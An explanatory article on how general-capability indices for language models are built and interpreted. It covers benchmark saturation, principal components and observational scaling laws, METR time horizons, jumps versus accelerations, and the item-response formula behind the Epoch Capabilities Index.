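# General-capability indices built from language model benchmarks

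## What a general-capability index is and why one is built

A general-capability index is a single number that summarises how well an AI model performs across many tests. The best-known indices cover large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Artificial Analysis, a company that tests commercial models, publishes the Intelligence Index. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, keeps its own index.

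People use general-capability indices to rank models and, more ambitiously, to judge how fast the technology is improving. How well the indices serve the second purpose depends on whether a single dimension describes the test results well enough for one number to summarize them, and whether the index would reflect the jump if a new model were far more capable than the earlier trend predicted.

### Benchmark scores and saturation

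An index is built from scores on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks on which a model receives a score, usually between 0 and 100%. GSM8K, for instance, consists of grade-school arithmetic word problems, while OTIS Mock AIME has problems in the style of an American competition for strong secondary-school students. The problems in FrontierMath are far harder, and some are close to mathematical research. A score depends as much on the tasks as on the model. In data from Epoch AI, Meta's Llama 2 70B (July 2023) scored 70% on GSM8K and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) scored 71% on OTIS Mock AIME. These scores don't show which model is more capable, because the two sets of problems differ so much in difficulty.

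Giving every model the same benchmark would solve this only temporarily, because benchmarks saturate, meaning that the best models score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. Epoch AI finds that saturation tends to set in within one to three years. The March 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 solved 1% of the OTIS Mock AIME problems. OpenAI's o1 reached 73% in December 2024 and GPT-5 reached 91% in August 2025, which leaves little room for later models to show improvement.

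A benchmark is useful for comparing models only if it is neither too easy nor too hard for them. GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-Coder 32B both scored 91% on GSM8K, which is too easy for them, but they are about six points apart on the ECI, a scale on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. GPT-4 and the much smaller Llama 3 8B both scored 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, which is too hard for them, but they are about nine ECI points apart. No single benchmark covers the whole range from the models of 2023 to those of today.

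### The score matrix

The remaining step is to combine many benchmarks. This starts with the score matrix, a table with models in rows and benchmarks in columns. The example below uses invented scores and lists the benchmarks in order of difficulty. A dash means nobody ran that benchmark on that model.

| Model | Benchmark 1 (easiest) | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 | Benchmark 4 (hardest) | Average of known scores |
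|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 10% | – | – | 32.5% |
| B | 90% | 40% | – | – | 65% |
| C | – | 75% | 20% | – | 47.5% |
| D | – | – | 60% | 15% | 37.5% |

Models A and D have no benchmark in common, so they can only be compared indirectly. B beat A on both tests they share, C beat B on benchmark 2, and D beat C on benchmark 3, which makes D the strongest of the four. Averaging the known scores instead puts B first and D third, because D took only the hard tests. Any method that summarizes such a table has to adjust for difficulty or fill in the missing scores.

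The indirect comparison assumes that the same ability put C ahead of B on benchmark 2 and D ahead of C on benchmark 3. If benchmark 2 tested programming and benchmark 3 tested law, D might be good at law but poor at programming, and the two results could not be combined to rank D above B.

Real matrices have more gaps than this one. One edition of the ECI used 1,123 scores for 147 models and 39 benchmarks, which fill about a fifth of the 5,733 cells. The gaps aren't random, because developers choose which results to announce, and Epoch AI acknowledges that they may pick the flattering ones. It tries to limit the bias by running benchmarks itself and by collecting results from independent leaderboards, which publish unflattering scores too. It also leaves out any model with fewer than four benchmark scores.

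### The positive manifold

Combining benchmarks into one index makes sense only if models that do better on one test also tend to do better on the others. Psychologists first found this pattern in people. They call it the positive manifold, meaning that all the tests in a set correlate positively with one another. In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman, in *General Intelligence*, compared boys at a small English preparatory school on classics, French, English, mathematics, music and the ability to tell two nearly identical tones apart. Every pair correlated positively, from 0.83 for classics and French down to 0.40 for music and pitch. Spearman concluded that dissimilar mental activities correlate because they all draw on a "common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". He didn't think this function explained everything. He estimated a 74% overlap between what two Latin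 exercises shared and what two French exercises shared, and attributed the rest to each language separately. The school had only 37 pupils, and Spearman wanted far more evidence before anyone accepted his conclusion as a general law. He nevertheless thought the common factor was real and, according to Science News' *Essence of g*, that it tapped into "mental energy".

Language models show a similar pattern, with similar exceptions. In Epoch AI's data, models that score high on OTIS Mock AIME generally do better on FrontierMath too. But xAI's Grok-3 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini, each in one particular setting, all scored 78% on OTIS Mock AIME and scored 6%, 10% and 19% on FrontierMath. Their ECI values are within two and a half points of one another, so the index reflects little of GPT-5 mini's threefold advantage over Grok-3 mini on the harder problems.

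### What the single number can be

Indices that look alike on a chart can rest on quite different claims, and a plain average rests on the most modest one. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 of the Intelligence Index averages nine evaluations in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), and each category counts for 25%. People choose these weights and decide how to put different kinds of results on one scale. For example, AA-Briefcase, a set of simulated office projects that carries 15% of the total, produces an Elo rating, which comes from head-to-head comparisons, as in chess. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000, so a rating of 1,000 enters the average as 25%.

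Anyone can see how an average is calculated, and it requires no theory of why a model does well. But all models must take the same tests for the comparison to be fair, and the publisher has to replace those tests once they saturate. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* describes how the company replaced saturated knowledge benchmarks with harder business tests in version 4.0. GPT-5.2 led at the time with a score of 51. A 51 on a later version with different tests would mean something else, so a chart that combines versions would reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models.

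A statistician can also calculate the weights from the data. The first principal component is the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variance among models, so it summarizes the table with as little loss as a single weighted sum allows. Every table of varying scores has a first principal component, even if the tests are unrelated, so finding one doesn't show that the tests are related. The share of variance it captures is more informative, but that share depends on which models and benchmarks are in the table.

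An estimate of a latent variable involves a stronger claim. A latent variable is not observed directly, so researchers infer it from the scores it should explain. The ECI is an estimate of this kind. Its formula treats a model's score on a benchmark as the result of the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, and Epoch AI estimates both from the available scores. This method could give D in the invented table a value on the same scale as A. Epoch AI likens the index to an IQ test, meant to capture a broad underlying capability, and warns that a highly specialised model may receive a low value despite great skill in its own field.

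Psychologists have argued for a century about whether such a number measures anything. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) uses a thermometer to distinguish scoring from measuring. The height of the mercury is a score, and it counts as a measurement of temperature because we understand how heat makes mercury expand. Truong and Koyejo adopt the psychometrician Denny Borsboom's definition, under which a test is valid for an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause the differences in the results. A good statistical fit is not enough to meet this definition, because the same scores could arise from skills that support one another directly, with no common cause. Truong and Koyejo concede that data often cannot show which explanation is right.

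This does not matter for many purposes, such as predicting which of two models will do better on a new test, which requires only that the correlations persist. It matters more for forecasting trends, because extending an index into the future assumes that whatever underlies it will keep behaving as it has.

### Time horizons

An index value has no unit, so a model at 150 is more capable than one at 140, but the 150 isn't an amount of anything concrete. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, built a measure with a familiar unit, time. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals to do the tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records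 how long they take. It then runs each model on the same tasks, fits a curve to the model's success rate against human time, and finds the duration at which the curve crosses 50%.

For GPT-5 the answer was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. That figure describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works alone; models usually finish several times faster than people do. It also doesn't mean that GPT-5 has an even chance on every task of that length. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

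METR researchers introduced the time-horizon measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. The measure covers a narrower range of tasks than an index does. METR (2026) notes that horizons on visual computer tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software tasks. It also notes that the error in horizon estimates has historically been about a factor of two in each direction.

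This measure also saturated. By May 2026 METR was warning that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In November it released an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI R&D were also becoming harder to measure. One of the new tasks asked models to design evaluations of AI systems. METR's staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Most benchmarks use tasks whose answers a computer can check, so an index may well miss weaknesses of this kind.

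Time horizons and indices can be used to check each other. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a 5-point gain corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon.

### Jumps and accelerations

"AI progress sped up" can mean a jump, which is a one-time rise in level well above the earlier trend, or an acceleration, which is a lasting increase in the rate of progress. The hypothetical index below rises by 10 points a year until a change in year 3.

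| Year | Steady trend | Jump | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 3 | 130 | 150 | 130 |
| 4 | 140 | 160 | 150 |
| 5 | 150 | 170 | 170 |
| 6 | 160 | 180 | 190 |

In the jump column, a model scores 150 in year 3, when the trend predicted 130. The extra 20 points equal two years of progress at the earlier rate, and afterwards the index again gains 10 points a year. In the acceleration column, the year 3 score is on trend, but the index then gains 20 points a year. Its slope ratio, the rate of rise after a chosen date divided by the rate before it, is 2. Both columns reach 170 in year 5, and an analyst who had only the readings for years 2 and 5 could not tell them apart.

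AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, measures a jump by how many years of earlier progress it equals. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives the example of computer chess, where the record jumped by a little over five years' worth of progress in 2007. The size of a jump depends on how one extends the old trend, which AI Impacts says is a matter of judgement. Large jumps are rare but do occur. The group's *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) lists ten events in the history of technology that were each worth more than a century of earlier progress on some measure.

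A jump and an acceleration also point to different causes. A single new idea could produce a jump. If AI systems helped to build their successors, each step would come a little faster than the last, which would look like an acceleration on an index. AI Impacts notes that this feedback would not strictly count as a discontinuity, however dramatic it became.

The distinction became relevant in November 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR had studied Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company's own index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, granted that the public models alone could also be explained by a single jump at Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model of spring 2026, with the rate otherwise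 unchanged. He thought the company's unreleased models ruled out that explanation.

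## Principal components and observational scaling laws

An index can show a jump or an acceleration only if its values are calculated from the scores in a known way. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the first principal component (PC1), is one of the simplest ways to calculate them. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) used the components to predict stronger models' performance on benchmarks left out of the analysis. This is a harder test of an index than fitting the scores it was calculated from.

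### Calculating the first principal component

Suppose that four invented models, W to Z, have taken the same two benchmarks.

| Model | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Standardised 1 | Standardised 2 | PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 20% | 10% | -1.34 | -1.34 | -1.90 |
| X | 40% | 30% | -0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Y | 60% | 20% | 0.45 | -0.45 | 0 |
| Z | 80% | 40% | 1.34 | 1.34 | 1.90 |

The analyst first standardises the scores by subtracting each benchmark's average and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. Benchmark 1 has an average of 50% and a standard deviation of 22.4 points, so Z's 80% becomes (80 - 50) / 22.4 = 1.34. Every benchmark then has a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 1.

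The next step is to find the weighted sum of standardised scores that varies most among the models. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights would always produce more variance. Here the best weights are 0.71 for each benchmark, so Z's value is 0.71 × 1.34 + 0.71 × 1.34 = 1.90. The values in the last column have a variance of 1.8, so PC1 captures 90% of the two benchmarks' total variance of 2.

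The second principal component captures the other 10%. It is the weighted sum that captures the most variance while being uncorrelated with PC1. Its weights are 0.71 and -0.71, so it measures how much better a model did on one benchmark than on the other. X and Y tie on PC1 and differ only on this second component. A table with more benchmarks has more components, and each captures less variance than the one before. Software finds all the weights at once, as the eigenvectors of the table of correlations between benchmarks, and the matching eigenvalues are the variances captured.

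Some analysts subtract the averages but don't divide by the standard deviation. In the invented table, benchmark 1 has twice the spread of benchmark 2. Without the division, the weights become 0.92 and 0.40, Y moves ahead of X, and PC1's share rises from 90% to 94%. Ruan and colleagues skipped the division, reasoning that most of their scores already lay between 0 and 1. Among their models, scores on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, ranged from 27% to 89%, while scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, ranged from about 32% to 60%. HellaSwag therefore had more influence on the components than TruthfulQA.

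PCA also needs a table with no missing scores. Ruan and colleagues first filled each empty cell with the benchmark's average. They then ran PCA, replaced those estimates with the values PC1 implied, and repeated these two steps until the estimates stopped changing. Fewer than 1% of their scores were missing, so the estimates hardly affected the result. In a matrix as sparse as the one behind the ECI, the result would depend mostly on the estimates, which would make the benchmarks look more alike than they are because each estimate follows PC1 exactly.

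### What the share of variance measures

The share of variance that PC1 captures largely restates how strongly the benchmarks correlate, so it adds little evidence about the nature of capability. The relationship is exact in the simplest case, where every pair of k standardised benchmarks has the same positive correlation r. PC1 then weights all the benchmarks equally, and because the squared weights sum to 1, each weight is 1/√k.

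The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus the correlations between all ordered pairs. There are k variances of 1 and k(k - 1) ordered pairs with correlation r. Squaring the weight contributes a factor of 1/k, so the variance of PC1 is

(k + k(k - 1)r) / k = 1 + (k - 1)r.

The total variance is k, which makes PC1's share

(1 + (k - 1)r) / k.

With 8 benchmarks and a correlation of 0.77, the share is (1 + 7 × 0.77) / 8, or 80%. The table gives the share for other cases.

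| Number of benchmarks | r = 0 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.77 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 65% | 75% | 89% | 95% |
| 8 | 13% | 39% | 56% | 80% | 91% |
| 40 | 3% | 32% | 51% | 78% | 90% |

With many benchmarks, the share is almost equal to r. With few, it is higher, so two benchmarks with a correlation of only 0.6 also produce a share of 80%. When correlations are unequal, as they are in real data, using the average correlation as r in the formula gives the lowest share that PC1 can have. Reporting that benchmarks correlate at about 0.77 on average and that PC1 captures about 80% of the variance is therefore reporting the same finding twice.

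Ruan and colleagues found that the first principal component (PC1) explained nearly 80% of the variance in benchmark scores across 77 open models. The models came from 21 families, each a set of models that one developer trained by a similar recipe at different sizes. All were base models, which have not had the further training that makes a chatbot follow instructions. The eight benchmarks covered general knowledge (MMLU), common sense (ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag and Winogrande), arithmetic word problems (GSM8K), programming (HumanEval), truthfulness (TruthfulQA) and a multilingual version of Winogrande. PC1, which they called "general capability", was a weighted average of all eight. They called the second component reasoning, because it emphasised mathematics and code, and the third programming.

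Together the three components captured about 97% of the variance. If all eight benchmarks had correlated equally at the average of 0.77, the total would have been about 86%, with the second and third components capturing under 3% each. The actual total was higher because the variance that PC1 left over was concentrated in a few directions, so some benchmarks shared more with each other than with the rest.

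Some benchmarks, such as TruthfulQA, depart from the common pattern. In the Pythia family, HellaSwag scores rose from 27% for the model with 70 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to 70% for the one with 12 billion, while TruthfulQA scores fell from 48% to 33%. A single number that rises with model size cannot reproduce both trends.

### Three equations

Developers had long used scaling laws to predict a model's error from the resources spent on training it. These resources are usually measured by training compute, the number of floating-point arithmetic operations (FLOPs) in the training run. A common estimate is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. Meta's Llama-2 7B has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which gives an estimate of 8.4 × 10²² FLOPs.

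An ordinary scaling law holds within one model family, and few families have more than five models to fit it to. Models from different families can't simply be pooled, because some families turn compute into performance far more efficiently than others. Training BLOOM, a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters, took about 3.9 × 10²³ FLOPs, more than four times as many as Llama-2 7B. BLOOM scored 31% on MMLU, compared with 44% for Llama-2 7B, and was also slightly behind on HellaSwag and HumanEval.

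Ruan and colleagues proposed placing a small set of capabilities between compute and performance. They called the result an observational scaling law, because it comes from observing existing models and requires no new training runs. Each model m has a capability vector S(m), a short list of numbers such as its values on the first three principal components. The first equation connects capabilities to ordinary benchmark scores:

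B(i, m) ≈ γ(i) · S(m)

Here B(i, m) is the score of model m on benchmark i, measured from the benchmark's average, and γ(i) holds the weights of that benchmark on the components. The second equation connects capabilities to training compute C within a family f:

S(m) ≈ θ(f) × log C(m) + ν(f)

Every tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount to each capability, but the amount θ(f) and the starting point ν(f) differ between families. The third equation predicts the model's score Y on a downstream task, meaning a task outside the original benchmarks:

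logit Y(m) ≈ β · S(m) + α

The logit, ln(Y / (1 - Y)), turns a score between 0 and 1 into an unbounded number, so the predicted score follows an S-shaped logistic curve as capability rises. Each task has its own weights β and constant α, which are the same for every model family. Families differ only in how efficiently they convert compute into capabilities, so the equations predict the same downstream score for any two models with the same capabilities, whatever their compute.

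The 97% figure from PCA supports the equation for benchmark scores. For the compute equation, Ruan and colleagues plotted PC1 against the logarithm of training compute within each model family and found nearly straight lines, with R² above 0.9 (an R² of 1 would be a perfect fit). This held even for BLOOM and for StarCoder, a family trained on code. The lines fit less well for the second and third components.

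The method computes S directly from observed scores, so the analyst does not need to know a model's compute. Ruan and colleagues were therefore able to apply the downstream equation to models such as GPT-4, whose training compute OpenAI has not published.

### Llama-2-equivalent FLOPs

The result of the downstream equation before the logistic curve, β · S + α, has no natural unit. Ruan and colleagues gave it one by asking how much compute a Llama-2 model would need to match a given model on the task. They fitted a straight line through the Llama-2 models, with the logarithm of their compute on one axis and their value of β · S + α on the other. If the line has slope w and intercept b, then

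log(Llama-2-equivalent FLOPs) = (β · S + α - b) / w.

BLOOM did worse than Llama-2 7B on most of the benchmarks, so its Llama-2-equivalent compute on a task that requires the same capabilities would be below Llama-2 7B's 8.4 × 10²² FLOPs, although its real compute was several times higher. A model family more efficient than Llama-2 would have an equivalent compute above its real compute.

The unit has two weaknesses. The weights β change from task to task, so a model has a different equivalent for each task. The line is based on only three models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, so any figure far above the largest of them is an extrapolation.

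### Tests on stronger models

Ruan and colleagues tested the equations' predictions by fitting them to weaker models and applying them to stronger ones. They usually split the models at the training compute of Llama-2 7B, which left 47 for fitting and 30 for testing. They also ran PCA on the weaker models alone, so that the components contained no information about the stronger ones. For comparison, they made the same predictions from training compute and from the number of parameters.

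The hardest cases were "emergent" abilities. Jason Wei and colleagues had argued in 2022 that some skills are absent in small models and appear abruptly in large ones, and so could not be predicted from small models. Ruan and colleagues tested four of the tasks behind that claim, all from BIG-Bench, a large collaborative benchmark: unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit numbers. For the two arithmetic tasks, they lowered the dividing line to a quarter of the usual value because many models below the usual line already had nearly perfect scores. They also removed GSM8K from the components because it might test the same skill.

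Predictions from capabilities were much more accurate than those from compute, even when the weaker models scored only slightly above chance. On an additional task, transcribing words into the phonetic alphabet, the curve did not match the later scores exactly. Ruan and colleagues suggested that this was because their eight benchmarks did not cover the skill well.

For agent tasks, in which a model takes a series of actions, Ruan and colleagues used instruction-tuned models and the benchmarks AgentBench and AgentBoard. They held out the top 10% of models on each benchmark, which were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and GPT-4 on AgentBoard. All of these did more than 10% better than the models used for fitting. The predictions were accurate and depended heavily on programming skill. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since a handful of held-out models can match a curve by luck. When they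 held out a fifth of the AgentBench models instead, the curve somewhat underestimated the strongest ones.

To avoid adjusting their method to fit the test results, even unintentionally, Ruan and colleagues published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and checked them against models released later. By 1 September they had 20 new models, including Llama 3.1 405B, which was far larger than the models they had used for fitting. The formulas for the emergent tasks predicted the new scores well. The prediction for GSM8K with plain prompting was somewhat off, but still better than the prediction based on compute.

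Ruan and colleagues tried predicting with one to four components, and three gave the most reliable results across the tasks. This is relevant to any single-number index because the second and third components improved the forecasts, even though PC1 captured most of the variance.

### Gradual curves and sudden gains

The published formulas show how a smooth curve can look like a sudden gain. The table gives the scores they predict for models at four levels of Llama-2-equivalent compute, each ten times the one before. The second and third levels match the compute of Llama-2 7B and 70B.

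| Task | 8.4 × 10²¹ FLOPs | 8.4 × 10²² | 8.4 × 10²³ | 8.4 × 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persian questions | 0.2% | 2% | 16% | 66% |
| Word unscrambling | 1% | 9% | 44% | 85% |
| Two-digit multiplication | 8% | 46% | 89% | 99% |
| Three-digit subtraction | 2% | 84% | 99.9% | 100% |

A researcher with one model at each level would conclude that subtraction appeared suddenly between the first level and the second. With dozens of models in between, the scores form a steep but continuous curve. The tests thus support the view that much apparent emergence comes from testing too few models.

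The choice of score can add to the effect. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (Truong, Tu et al., 2026) notes that accuracy, which counts an answer as right or wrong, can jump between model sizes while the probability the model gives to the right answer improves more steadily.

But these tests have capability or compute on the horizontal axis, while an index that tracks AI progress has time there. The equations allow capability itself to rise suddenly over time. A developer who uses a hundred times as much compute as before moves two tenfold steps along the line at once, and a new model family with a better recipe can start far above the old ones, much as Llama-2 7B matched or beat BLOOM with a fraction of the compute. In either case, the downstream equation would predict a sharp rise on many tasks together. An index should detect such jumps, but the tests of observational scaling laws provide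 no evidence about how likely they are.

They do suggest that PC1 could help to measure one. Ruan and colleagues found that PC1 kept rising smoothly across about five orders of magnitude of compute, whereas HellaSwag and Winogrande saturated for large models and MMLU and GSM8K stayed at chance for small ones. But PC1 is a weighted sum of percentages, so it stops rising once a model scores near 100% on every benchmark in the set. Models just below this ceiling also bunch together, because the last few points on a benchmark are often the hardest to gain. Harder benchmarks would raise the ceiling but also change the scale, as they do for the Intelligence Index.

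### A test of the principal components

PCA treats every difference between scores as a difference in capability. If a benchmark has an odd answer format that confuses some models, the resulting score differences affect the components too. Factor analysis instead gives each benchmark its own error term, so the shared factors don't have to account for variation specific to that benchmark.

In his Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) tested whether this matters for prediction. He used the scores of 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult BIG-Bench tasks. He hid one task at a time and estimated each model's capabilities from the other 18. He then fitted a line to the weakest 80% of models on the hidden task and used it to predict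 the scores of the strongest 20%. One version used five principal components, following Ruan and colleagues. A second used five factors that also depended on the logarithm of the number of parameters, with separate error terms. A third used only the number of parameters.

| Method | Average squared error on the strongest models |
|---|---|
| Factors that depend on model size | 1.156 |
| Principal components | 1.473 |
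| Model size alone | 3.561 |

The errors are on a transformed scale similar to the logit, so their relative sizes matter more than their absolute values. The factor model had a lower error than the principal components on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference in average error was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). Two tasks, working out when a person could have visited a place and who in a chain of people is telling the truth, account for more than half of the principal components' total error. The thesis therefore gives little evidence that principal components, the simpler method, forecast worse.

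Kearns also questioned what PC1 measures. It captured 76% of the variance in one of his runs and at least 73% in all of them. Because it rose with the number of parameters, he called it a proxy for model size. But in his own results, predicting hidden tasks from size alone gave more than twice the error of predicting them from PC1 and the lesser components. The components evidently also reflect differences between models of the same size, such as better training data.

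### Models trained in new ways

The compute equation has separate constants for each family, which can be estimated only from existing models. *Sloth* (Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that Ruan and colleagues could therefore predict a model's scores on some benchmarks only after it had been trained and scored on others. A developer deciding whether to pay for a large training run needs a forecast before the model exists.

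Sloth makes that forecast by assuming that families start at different levels of capability but gain from extra resources at the same rate, so one small model is enough to place a new family. It also treats the numbers of parameters and training tokens separately instead of combining them into compute. Maia Polo and colleagues collected 30 families and 12 benchmarks, gave Sloth only the smallest model of a family, and predicted the performance of the larger ones. Sloth often had smaller errors than the alternatives, including one that combined PCA with training compute.

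Maia Polo and colleagues named the three underlying skills in their model reasoning, knowledge and instruction following. Reasoning depended mainly on the number of parameters, while knowledge depended strongly on both parameters and training data. They acknowledge that the names are interpretations, and the instruction-following skill no longer appeared as such when they allowed four skills.

Sloth's starting point for each family captures everything particular to that family, including the quality of its data and any later training. If a developer invents a better method, the small model scores higher and the forecast for the larger ones rises with it. But Sloth cannot predict the invention itself, and its forecast will be wrong if the new method also changes how fast capability grows with size. Maia Polo and colleagues warn that the most flexible version of Sloth is not guaranteed to work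 for a model very different from those in its data.

This limit is more serious for models that learn to reason at length. Ruan and colleagues measured capabilities with basic prompting techniques and left fine-tuning and heavier computation when answering to future work. Their newest test models predate September 2024, so none was a reasoning model like OpenAI's o1. Such a model can gain much more on mathematics than on factual knowledge, which would change the balance among the components. The weights β, estimated on older models, might then predict its downstream scores badly. The Phi family, which Microsoft trained partly on synthetic text, is a small early example. Phi models benefited earlier than others from chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its steps, but the benefit grew more slowly with scale.

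Ruan and colleagues also acknowledge contamination as a limitation. If benchmark questions leak into one model family's training data, its capability vector rises without any gain in skill.

Truong and colleagues avoided the differences between model families by using a controlled experiment. They used 6,612 checkpoints, or versions saved during training, of models with 4 million to 1 billion parameters trained on 25 different data mixtures. Like Ruan and colleagues, they found that ability rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. They calculated ability from individual questions instead of whole benchmarks, giving each question its own difficulty, and then predicted which data mixture would produce the best model at the largest size.

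With only 50 questions per benchmark, the method matched conventional scaling laws on three of ten benchmarks and did better on four. It failed on the other three, BoolQ, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, where almost all questions were about equally difficult and so did little to distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. Ability estimated on the easier ARC questions also predicted scores on the harder ones. The models were tiny by current standards, so the results are weak evidence about frontier models. The method also needs the difficulty of every question in advance, which can only be estimated from the answers of models that have already taken the test. Truong and colleagues list observational scaling laws as a possible extension of the method.

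## Item response models and the Epoch Capabilities Index

The first principal component needs a nearly complete table of scores and stops rising once models approach 100% on every benchmark. Education researchers developed item response models for a similar problem, comparing students who had taken different exams. These models assume that the chance of answering an item (a test question) correctly depends on the test-taker's ability minus the item's difficulty, and they need only some overlap between the tests people took. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same idea to AI models and whole benchmarks.

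### The formula

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score of model m on benchmark b is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m - D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(-x)).

C_m is the model's capability (not its compute, which C stood for in the scaling laws above), and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale. If the two are equal, the expression in brackets is 0 and σ(0) is 50%, so a benchmark's difficulty is the capability at which a model scores 50%.

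The logistic function σ reverses the logit and turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. For example, σ(1) is 73%, σ(2) is 88% and σ(-2) is 12%. The slope α_b sets how fast the score rises around the benchmark's difficulty. The slope is steep when all the questions are about equally hard, because models go from failing most of them to solving most of them within a short range of capability. A mixture of easy and hard questions produces a shallow slope.

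WeirdML consists of unusual machine-learning problems and ARC-AGI of abstract visual puzzles, but both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI scale.

| Expected score | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Model at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Model at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Model at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

Near ECI 145, one more ECI point raises the predicted score by about 5 percentage points on ARC-AGI but only 2 on WeirdML. If an awkward answer format lowers a model's score by 5 percentage points, the model's implied capability falls by about 1 ECI point on ARC-AGI and by 2.5 on WeirdML. ARC-AGI, the steeper benchmark, therefore measures the capability of models near ECI 145 more precisely, but it saturates sooner. By ECI 165, the formula predicts 98% on ARC-AGI and 83% on WeirdML.

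Under this formula, ten more points add 10 × α_b to the logit of the score, whatever the model's starting level. That multiplies the odds of success by about 8 on ARC-AGI and about 2 on WeirdML. This is why Epoch AI can describe a rise from 100 to 110 as equally impressive, in theory, as a rise from 140 to 150. But the equality follows from the choice of a logistic curve. A differently shaped curve could stretch one part of the scale and compress another, which could make a straight trend on a chart of progress curve.

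### Linking two benchmarks

Suppose that benchmark E is easy, benchmark H is hard, and three invented models have the following scores.

| Model | Score on E | Score on H |
|---|---|---|
| P | 73% | 12% |
| Q | 88% | 50% |
| R | – | 88% |

The analyst first sets the scale by giving E a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. P's score of 73% on E equals σ(1), so P has a capability of 1. Q's 88% equals σ(2), so Q has a capability of 2.

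These two values determine H's difficulty and slope. Q scores 50% on H, so H has a difficulty of 2. P's capability is one unit below that difficulty, and P scores 12%, which is σ(-2). So α_H × (1 - 2) = -2, and the slope is 2. R scores 88% on H, so 2 × (C_R - 2) = 2 and R's capability is 3. R was not tested on E, but the formula predicts a score of σ(3), or 95%.

Calibrating H this way requires at least two models of different capability that took both tests. If only Q had taken both, H's difficulty would still be 2 but its slope would be unknown, and R's estimated capability could be 4 (with a slope of 1) or 2.5 (with a slope of 4). Errors in the linking scores also affect R's estimated capability. If Q had scored 55% on H instead of 50%, that estimate would be 2.8.

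### Fitting 1,324 scores

Real scores don't match any set of capabilities, difficulties and slopes exactly, so the analyst looks for the values that come closest. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) did this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, ranging from common-sense tests from 2019 to FrontierMath. Researchers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind wrote the paper, and Google DeepMind paid for it. The researchers had 1,324 scores, covering about 19% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They dropped models with three or fewer benchmark scores and, when a model had several scores on the same benchmark from different test settings, kept the highest.

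The formula has 179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes, or 255 unknowns in all. Ho and colleagues chose the values that minimised the sum of squared differences between predicted and actual scores. A missing score adds nothing to this sum, so the method, unlike principal component analysis, doesn't have to fill it in. The frontier's capability rose roughly in a straight line over time, and the method did not assume this trend, because it uses no release dates or training compute.

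The fit includes a small penalty on large parameter values. A logistic curve never reaches 100%, so without a penalty, the best-fitting capability of a model with perfect scores on every benchmark would be infinite. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the penalty in the least-squares version of the index as 0.1 times the sum of the squared capabilities, difficulties and slopes, divided by the number of free parameters. If the paper used the same formula, GPT-5's capability of 2.65 added about as much to the quantity the fit minimizes as missing one score by 5 percentage points.

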